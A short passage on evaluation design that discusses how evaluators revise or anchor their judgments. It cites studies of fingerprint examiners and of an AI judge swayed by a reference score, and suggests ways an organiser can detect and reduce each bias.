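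People sometimes change their first judgment. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes fingerprint examiners who had declared a match. When researchers gave them a misleading reason to expect an error, they tended to change their decision to "no match" or "cannot decide". These examiners were not following a staged procedure, and a written record of their reasons might have made them more careful.

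Anchoring, in which an early number pulls later judgments towards it, is the opposite problem. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) found that an AI judge gave higher scores when its prompt included the average score of a human reference group. An evaluator's own first score might have a similar effect, especially if changing it means admitting a mistake in writing. Requiring a reason only when the score changes makes this worse, so an organiser could also require one when it stays the same.

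The organiser can find out which problem is more common by checking the recorded changes against known answers. If most changes turn right verdicts into wrong ones, the evaluators are trusting labels too much, and a rule like Hubble's, which limits what the reveal can change, may help. If evaluators rarely change a verdict even when the source has an excellent record, the organiser could give the first verdict and the revealed information to a fresh evaluator. The fresh evaluator has no earlier decision to defend but might still anchor on the first verdict.
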